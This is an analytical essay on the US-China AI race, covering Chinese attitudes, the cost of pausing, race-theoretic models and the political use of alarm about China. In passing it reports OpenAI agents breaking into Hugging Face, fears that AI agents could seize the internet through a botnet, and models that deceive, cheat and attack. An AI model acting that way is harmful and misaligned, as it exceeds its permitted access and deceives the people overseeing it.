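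More surprisingly, in mid-November the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

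Belief in an intelligence explosion makes some people want to stop AI development and others, like the Biden officials, want to reach AGI first. So although the *Qiushi* article is evidence that people close to the leadership are taking the idea seriously, it gives little indication of what they would do if they came to believe it.

Chinese companies had become more open about self-improvement by then. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

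### How China talks about America

American politicians often describe China as a rival that might build an all-powerful machine, while Chinese officials and executives mostly describe the United States as a country that cuts off supplies. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, several Chinese participants told Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that export controls and trade blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main complaint. The gesture they most often asked for was removing Chinese organisations from a blacklist. Xi's answer to the restrictions is self-reliance, and in 2025 he told the Politburo that China needed AI hardware and software under its own control.

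Chinese executives tend to sound unworried about an American lead. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in early 2026 that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, contrasts China's practical problems with an American search for answers to philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports on an article in which the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that huge American spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry.

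China does compete for prestige. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, celebrates Kimi K3 as a member of the "China team". Xi said in 2018 that AI would help China take the initiative in global technological competition. But China could want to be a leading power in AI, the goal of the 2017 plan, and still think that the competition has no finishing line.

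China's official language also changes with its relations with the United States. In July 2026 Beijing accused Washington of technological bullying. After Trump and Xi met in September, the Foreign Ministry said it respected Trump's decision to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). All of this is what people in China chose to say in public or to foreign visitors, and Xi's private view of an American AGI may be quite different.

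### China's diplomacy on AI

China has made a series of proposals for governing AI internationally: a general statement of principles in 2023, a plan to help other countries develop AI in 2024, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The 2025 plan called for "global solidarity". Trump's AI Action Plan, released the same month, opened with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* argues that China's cooperative language probably reflects both conviction and diplomatic strategy.

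Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke take the conviction seriously. They cite the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in February 2025 with government support as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. They also partly blame Washington for the lack of cooperation, because it had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main research institutes, on a trade blacklist.

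On a sceptical reading, China wants international rules to match those its own companies already follow. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, report that Chinese authorities filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards bodies in 2025. As an example of the kind of rule that might spread, they cite a Chinese standard that requires developers to check 4,000 items from each set of training data and reject the set if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, which in practice includes facts that the Party dislikes. If other countries adopted similar rules, American companies would have to build special versions of their models, accept censorship or leave those markets.

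Wong and Fedasiuk add that Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A government that has bought Chinese equipment and hired Chinese advisers may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules.

The two writers are mainly concerned with American companies' share of foreign markets, and they show convincingly that Beijing would benefit. But a government can benefit from a policy and also believe in it. The word "safety" is also ambiguous. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that when Beijing says AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", it means both that people should be able to keep control of the system and that the system should not spread politically sensitive material. An American negotiator could agree with the first requirement but strongly object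 to the second.

A better test of Beijing's sincerity would be whether it accepts limits that go against its own interests. By the end of November 2026, there was little evidence on this. The US and Chinese governments had agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting gave few details.

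### Whether American alarm could start the race

In a *security dilemma*, one country takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees those steps as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Ó hÉigeartaigh, like Rendall and colleagues, fears that the story of an AI race could come true this way.

China's chip industry is the best evidence that the country reacts to American pressure. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration followed with wider controls. Chan says these actions "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese government and turned a long-standing ambition into an urgent programme. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent.

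The ban on Nvidia's best chips directly caused part of that shift, and China was planning as early as 2014 to become a leader in semiconductors. The programme was also a response to an actual loss of supplies, so it is weaker evidence of how Beijing reacts to speeches.

The evidence that American rhetoric alone has an effect in China is a single anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. One remark proves little, but the effect is plausible. Americans who oppose regulation argue that China won't wait, and Chinese opponents of regulation can now cite the plan to make the same argument about America.

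The larger claim, that alarm will push Beijing into a race for AGI, is conjecture. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. That would be dangerous, but it is not a race to AGI. Americans have been warning of an AI race since 2017, and nine years later there is still no sign of a Chinese crash programme. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who favour racing usually claim the opposite, that China would race whatever America did. The alarm's effect is also hard to test, since nobody can observe how China would have acted without it.

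If Beijing does change its mind, the reason may be that it has lost confidence in catching up. A country can tolerate coming second if it can copy the winner within months. If the new limits on rented chips and the better defences against distillation slow that copying, China will have more reason to want to be first. It would have even more reason if it expected an intelligence explosion, because it couldn't count on having time to catch up afterwards.

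## Whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead

If the United States slowed down, China could overtake it even if Beijing has no plan to build AGI first, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would presumably keep improving their models for their own reasons. American politicians who oppose new rules for AI companies often cite this risk as their main objection.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes several versions of the argument that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. Vice President JD Vance fears that if America pauses to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the PRC is the People's Republic of China). Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants AI in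 many more military systems, said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Sacks had made a similar objection to Biden's order on AI.

The argument is stronger than some of these slogans. Companies need time to comply with rules, and the American lead is only months long, so a delay that would hardly matter in most industries could erase it. Congress can't restore a lost lead by passing a law, the way it can tighten a weak safety law the next year. If AI can improve itself, the loss might also be permanent, and Americans would depend on technology under Beijing's control.

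But politicians often use this argument against policies that would slow AI development by very different amounts. A company might need only a few days of staff time to publish its safety tests, while a six-month halt in training would delay its work by about six months. An agreement with China might leave the American lead unchanged if both countries kept it, but shrink it a great deal if only the United States did.

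In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University and is affiliated with Yale, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts that AI raises real national security problems, but argues that deregulation would solve them only if rules slow companies down considerably, the lead gained by dropping those rules lasts, and a country that gets ahead without safeguards is safer for it. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

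### The price of safety rules

The blogger Scott Alexander, who sympathises with the campaign for AI safety, estimated in 2025 what the safety laws then under discussion would cost. His Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks mainly at California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Such bills broadly require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

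Alexander estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumes the same work would cost OpenAI $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6, which he expects to be at least $25 billion. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the total to about 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for what campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits. Together, these would reduce America's advantage in compute, which he puts at tenfold, to about 9.8-fold.

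Alexander also says that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, reducing the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens that lead by log(10/9.8) ÷ log(10), or about 0.9 per cent, which is three to six days.

Selling chips to China would shorten the American lead far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which allowing exports of advanced chips would cut the American advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by between eight and 17 months. He finds it strange that Sacks and others who oppose safety rules because of China also want to loosen the controls on chips. He doubts Sacks's argument that selling chips to China would keep it from building its own.

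The estimate of a few days seems about right for the laws Alexander had in mind, and the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were several times higher. But the estimate doesn't apply to a law that makes companies wait. If a regulator took three months to approve each model, a company would lose three months of sales even if the paperwork were cheap.

Rules for AI users could also weaken the American lead. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess every year whether it discriminates. Alexander worries more about this kind of law, because it could discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI at all, and China hopes to gain its advantage by putting AI to use. Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, reply that democratic oversight can speed up adoption as well as slow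 it down, since hospitals and police forces want systems they can rely on. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how well the rule is written.

Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness but could encourage cleaner technology. This supports the claim that sensible rules do little harm to competitiveness more strongly than the claim that they help a country get ahead.

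### A race without a finish line

A rule that used up much of the American lead might still be worth having if that lead had little value. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, point out that the space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but the AI race has no such end, so a country that is ahead this year has to stay ahead next year. They think the only way to win for good would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission, and that politicians who want that should say so openly.

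They also argue that a leader speeds up its followers. Before September 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that a model would improve greatly by using more computing power to reason before it answered. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. Google similarly helped an American rival when it published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this argument, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also "accelerates the field".

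Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. To copy these, a rival needs factories and practical skill as well as the idea. They think knowledge about AI leaks much more easily.

Leaks explain why China stays close, but a short lead can still be useful, as the repairs to Firefox showed. Each lead has been brief, yet American models have stayed ahead. The same objection applies to Abiri's claim that advantages disappear in months. He also relies on a fall in the gap from nine to two per cent, which comes from an earlier edition of Stanford's index and seems to be another percentage with an arbitrary zero.

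Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson's argument. They expect diminishing returns, and think China would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. Diminishing returns are plausible, but China would not necessarily catch up just by starting the same process later. If both countries' systems then improved at the same rate, China would stay the same number of months behind, and each month would represent more progress than before.

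Abiri's strongest point is that a company that skips precautions to stay ahead of China may endanger Americans directly, for example by creating a model that helps people make biological weapons. The danger would also spread if other companies copied the model's abilities through distillation, which can pass on dangerous skills without the safeguards. A skill that an American lab developed in a hurry could appear months later in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

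### Slowing down by as much as the lead

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, a more demanding step than safety tests. Amodei says this doesn't mean halting training, and in November he again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

He changed his mind for two reasons. He writes that since about that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

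Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He says that learning about dangerous AI from the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers now have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a framework by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the extra time matters. In this framework, AI development is safe only while a developer's most capable system is below the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. A slower pace gives researchers longer to work with the systems at each level.

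His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and a speed, and finally governments would try to reach agreements with China. Anthropic has committed to the first step. In a sentence that Qian quotes, he says of the second that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead". He expects Chinese companies to pull ahead if American ones slow down by more than that lead.

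Anthropic's chief executive also wants to widen the United States' lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks chip controls, better security and measures against theft could do this over the next three to five years. Those measures would also hurt Anthropic's competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for everyone to slow down.

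A made-up example shows how much slowing down might cost. Suppose American labs are 8 months ahead and stop completely for 6. If Chinese progress is independent of American progress, the lead shrinks to 2 months. But if half of Chinese progress is copied from American labs, and that half stops when they do, China gains only 3 months and the lead is still 5. In general,

lead afterwards = lead before − pause × (1 − share copied).

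Chinese labs would still have 8 months of American work to catch up on, but whether they could keep copying at full speed depends on how copying works. Suppose Chinese labs would be 16 months behind on their own, and copying always closes half of the remaining gap. After a six-month American pause, they would be 10 months behind on their own, and copying would reduce that to 5, the same answer as before.

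But copying cannot take anyone past the leader. In this example Chinese labs would catch up after 16 months, which is how far behind they would have been without any copying. So for a long pause the important number is how far behind China would be on its own. ChinaTalk estimates that gap at 13 or 14 months, mainly because the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute. On that estimate, American labs could stop for a little over a year before Chinese labs caught up, or work at half speed for a little over two years, which would delay American progress by the same amount.

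Amodei's extra year would therefore barely fit within the American lead, and two years would not. The estimate is rough, and the gap in a particular skill such as hacking may be smaller. The estimate may also be too pessimistic, because copying saves Chinese labs money that they can spend on their own research. If American labs gave them less to copy, that research might slow down too.

ChinaTalk considers gentler ways of slowing down, such as limiting the compute that companies use to develop models. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. American labs that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead, which is surprisingly little for such a severe restriction.

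Another option is for companies to keep building models but wait longer before releasing them. Chinese labs would then have to wait longer for new models to copy, so the real lead might stay the same or grow. Testers would also have more time with each model before the public got it. The delay would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use the unreleased model to build a better one.

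Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that all of this is too little. He believes researchers need many years of slowdown to make the risk of superintelligence very small. If he is right, no plausible lead over China is long enough, and the United States would need China to slow down as well.

### Whether a longer lead makes developers more careful

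A lead gives American companies time for safety work, but they may not use it that way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known attempt to analyse this mathematically. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

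The teams also feel some *enmity*, *e*, towards one another. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows the leading team is more capable than the second team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*). Cutting corners is worth it only if

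*s* − Δ > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*. Above that level, the second team would have a reason to undercut it on safety. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

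This supports Amodei's belief that a longer lead allows more caution. But in this calculation, halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. The enmity that matters is the second team's, which here means how much Beijing would hate to see America win. If chip controls doubled the American lead but also doubled that enmity, the risk would stay the same.

More competitors usually make disaster more likely. Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals', and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When *e* = 1, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/*n*, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by cutting corners than a team with one.

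Information can also increase the danger. If the two teams in that example learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because they often discover that they are nearly equal and the leader then has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

Later models have complicated this result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that countries are safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own. As in the older model, countries cut corners when they learn they are close, but they compete less when they learn they are far apart. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. This supports the case for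 Amodei's embedded evaluators, who could assure each company that the others were not secretly racing ahead.

All these models simplify a great deal. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader gains nothing from speed once it is sure of winning, so it uses its whole advantage to improve safety. A real company could use the advantage to earn more money instead.

An American company's closest rival is usually another American company. A seven-month lead over Moonshot gives OpenAI little room for caution if Anthropic is only weeks behind. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more tests. But OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor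 releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

The United States can use its lead over China to develop AI more cautiously only if American companies also stop racing one another. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei wants an exemption from antitrust law so that companies can agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Such an agreement might also protect the companies that are already ahead, which is a good reason to have a government set the limit instead.

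### Slowing down together

If China slowed down by the same amount, the United States could take as long as it liked without losing its lead, but it would be hard to make sure that China did. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, a fiercely partisan article, argues that nobody could check, so an agreement would slow down "exactly one country: ours". It compares such an agreement to the Paris climate agreement, under which America promised early cuts while China promised only that its emissions would peak by about 2030.

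The worry that countries could not check each other's compliance is serious. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests banned explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not those underground, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War agreements that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

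Amodei would begin with agreements that China could break without doing much harm. Kumari reports that the first would be bans on particular dangerous uses, followed by shared testing, a global standards body and perhaps a limit on AI self-improvement. Amodei thinks a general slowdown would be much harder to agree on, because the reward for cheating could be enormous.

Another race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, suggests a different priority. The New Indian Express explains that in one of its scenarios, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. This scenario ends when the second country decides that a catastrophe would be worse for it than it had thought, whereas cutting off its chips does not end it. If the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion reflects what China's leaders think, that belief may already be spreading in Beijing. American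 researchers could encourage it by sharing evidence of accidents, which would give away much less than sharing models or chips.

Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. Under the assumptions of the pause example, six months of failed talks would shorten the American lead by three to six months.

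## How alarm about Chinese AI is used in American politics

When American politicians say that the country cannot slow down on AI because of China, they are often arguing against a particular bill. Others have cited China to argue for defence contracts, coal power, and both tighter and looser chip controls. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

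The article that quotes her grew out of a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, who trace how the technology industry has used the idea of a race since 2017. They accept that some people who talk about a race sincerely believe in it. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the study, compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

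Showing that a company warned about China and later got what it wanted is much easier than showing that the warning was the reason, because presidents, governors and senators have their own reasons for acting.

### Against rules for AI companies

In 2018, senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors with different rules. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed, but it had not passed one before either, so the warning may have made no difference.

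According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, Senator Ted Cruz warned at a hearing in the autumn of 2016 that ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia could have grave implications for national security. Beijing published its AI plan months later.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, not that it would help China. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

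*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses first linked lightly regulated AI with American values and that several senators then took up the link. Speakers also warned against copying China's state-driven rules. That warning is hard to reconcile with the fear that regulation would let China take the lead, because if regulation slows AI companies down, China's heavy regulation should be slowing its own. Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, instead talked about regulating AI in an American way.

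By May 2025 the two parties sounded much the same. Abiri quotes a Senate hearing that month where Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cruz was promoting a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, argued that year that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

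In July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. Cantwell had helped lead the opposition, and even Cruz voted to remove it once a compromise collapsed. So Samm Sacks's open secret has its limits. Hardly anyone in the Senate disputed that there was a race with China, but the race did not persuade senators to give up their own states' laws.

The companies kept asking for *preemption*, a federal law or order that overrides state laws. Trump signed an executive order threatening states that passed AI laws he did not like. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (May 2026) reported that large technology firms were lobbying Congress harder for a single national standard. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the case in terms of America's "global competitiveness", a milder version of the same argument. Congress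 had still not agreed on a law, and Connecticut had passed a new one two weeks earlier. Another panellist pointed out that every such state law makes preemption harder, because Congress has more to override.

### The order Trump postponed

The best-documented case is a fairly modest executive order, drafted by the White House in May 2026, that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording and that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the testing scheme. Hours before the signing ceremony on 21 May, Trump called it off. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order, that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

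Trump himself gave China as his reason for holding back a safety measure, but it is less clear that China was the deciding factor. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One source said the main reason for the delay was Trump's general dislike of regulation, and added that Sacks hated the order too.

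Semafor also heard that the three men had persuaded the White House, with help from sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Zuckerberg and Musk both run companies that build advanced models, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the accounts of what they did come from anonymous sources, and Musk publicly denied pressing Trump to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives a more mundane possible reason, that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

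The order also drew practical objections. One person in the industry asked why it gave the Treasury a leading role in finding security flaws, which is normally the work of other agencies, and whether a company that had handed a model to the US government could still let allied governments test it.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). It shortened the testing period to 30 days. A source told Axios that Sacks had obtained the shorter period, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, and limited it to advanced models. The order also bars anyone from using it to create a licensing system. Politico called the order the industry's latest victory, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

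America's lead over China can hardly have changed in those 12 days. If Trump was sincerely worried about the lead, cutting voluntary testing by 60 days was enough to reassure him. The cut probably mattered more to the companies, which can't earn money from a finished model until they release it.

### "The only one that is happy about it is China"

Trump went much further in September, after Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed. In a series of posts, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

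The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* takes this to mean that China was behind the conspiracy, but the words it quotes claim only that China was pleased. The difference matters because a claim that China is organising the opposition needs evidence of organisers, while almost any American policy that slows AI might please a rival. Beijing did not sound especially pleased, since on the same Monday China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Party's control of the country.

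Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the standard argument that a moratorium on AI development would let China get ahead. Other Republicans were less worried. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks. In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had proposed putting independent government auditors inside AI labs and giving the federal government a "kill switch" for emergencies. It was far from clear that Johnson would allow a vote on any such bill. A Speaker can keep a bill off the floor even if most members would support it, so the China argument can stop a bill even if very few people accept it.

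David Sacks wrote that he would support companies that chose to slow down because their unreleased models were frightening. But he argued against a regulatory approval process and an antitrust exemption by accusing the companies of wanting to form a cartel and of fearing lawsuits if their products helped someone carry out a damaging cyberattack. People who dislike AI regulation have plenty of arguments that don't involve China, and many would presumably still oppose it if China had no AI industry.

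### For money and permits

Altman's attempt to get money from Washington in 2017 is the plainest example of someone using a Chinese threat as a sales pitch, and it seems to have failed. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* cites a *New Yorker* report that when officials asked Altman how he knew about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", he replied, "I've heard things". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). Altman may have believed the rumour, but he was asking for billions of dollars based on a claim officials couldn't confirm. OpenAI ended up raising billions privately instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

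Defence contractors were more successful at using the alarm. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million.

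Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors discuss the warnings and the contracts together, but the connection between them is an inference. Wang gave that testimony in July 2023, the year after Scale won its contract, so the testimony cannot have won it. The Pentagon also had military reasons to want more AI, and it had been asking technology companies for help since at least 2019. It is reasonable to think that years of talk about China made Congress more willing to pay, but nobody has shown that a particular speech led to a particular contract.

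The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* addressed to the president. It read "America Must Win the AI War" and included a link to a five-point plan.

OpenAI's requests that year were broader. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent a document that mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, have the government use more AI, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Some of this is plausible. If Chinese companies can train on any book and American ones cannot, the American companies are at a disadvantage. But looser restrictions would also deprive authors of licensing income they might otherwise get, and would save OpenAI money whether or not it ever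 beat a Chinese rival.

The finished plan gave OpenAI much of what it asked for, including faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, but it left copyright alone. It is uncertain how much OpenAI's document contributed, since Trump had promised to cut regulation and expand energy production long before OpenAI made its proposals. The AI Now Institute argues that American AI companies benefit more generally when politicians treat economic and security goals as a single race, because the government then becomes their patron.

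Members of Congress have linked the AI race with China to causes only loosely related to AI. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, mentioned an AI "arms race" as his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, also a Kentucky Republican, said America was about to lose the race because China was building coal-fired power stations, and called for more coal production at home. Data centres need electricity and chips need minerals, but relaxing pollution rules to speed up refineries does the same harm to people living nearby whether or not there is a race.

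Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use it "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their merits. Even some supporters had tired of hearing that America had to win the race. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, worried at a hearing that everyone kept saying it and asked what strategies they had for winning.

### For and against selling chips

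Anthropic and Nvidia want nearly opposite policies on chips, but both have told Washington that their policy would help America win the race. Each company would profit from the policy it prefers. Nvidia has called the controls that Anthropic wants to tighten "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted stronger controls.

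Anthropic and Nvidia can both appeal to winning the AI race with China because they disagree about what winning means, and the slogan doesn't settle which of them is right. Anthropic takes it to mean having the most capable models, which makes a chip sold to a Chinese lab a loss, while Nvidia and Sacks take it to mean that other countries depend on American technology, which makes the same sale a gain.

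Each side has won a decision from the Trump administration, which relaxed its restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chip and later stopped Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad. Both decisions had supporters with money at stake, but no public account of either is as detailed as the reporting on the postponed safety order, so the companies' influence on them mostly has to be inferred.

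Democrats have used the AI race with China to criticize Trump. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of giving away American advantages by treating export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". He wanted a law to restrict sales of the most advanced chips. With support from both parties, the committee has also approved a bill that would require some chips to contain a mechanism for checking their location. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said the bill was about winning the arms race.

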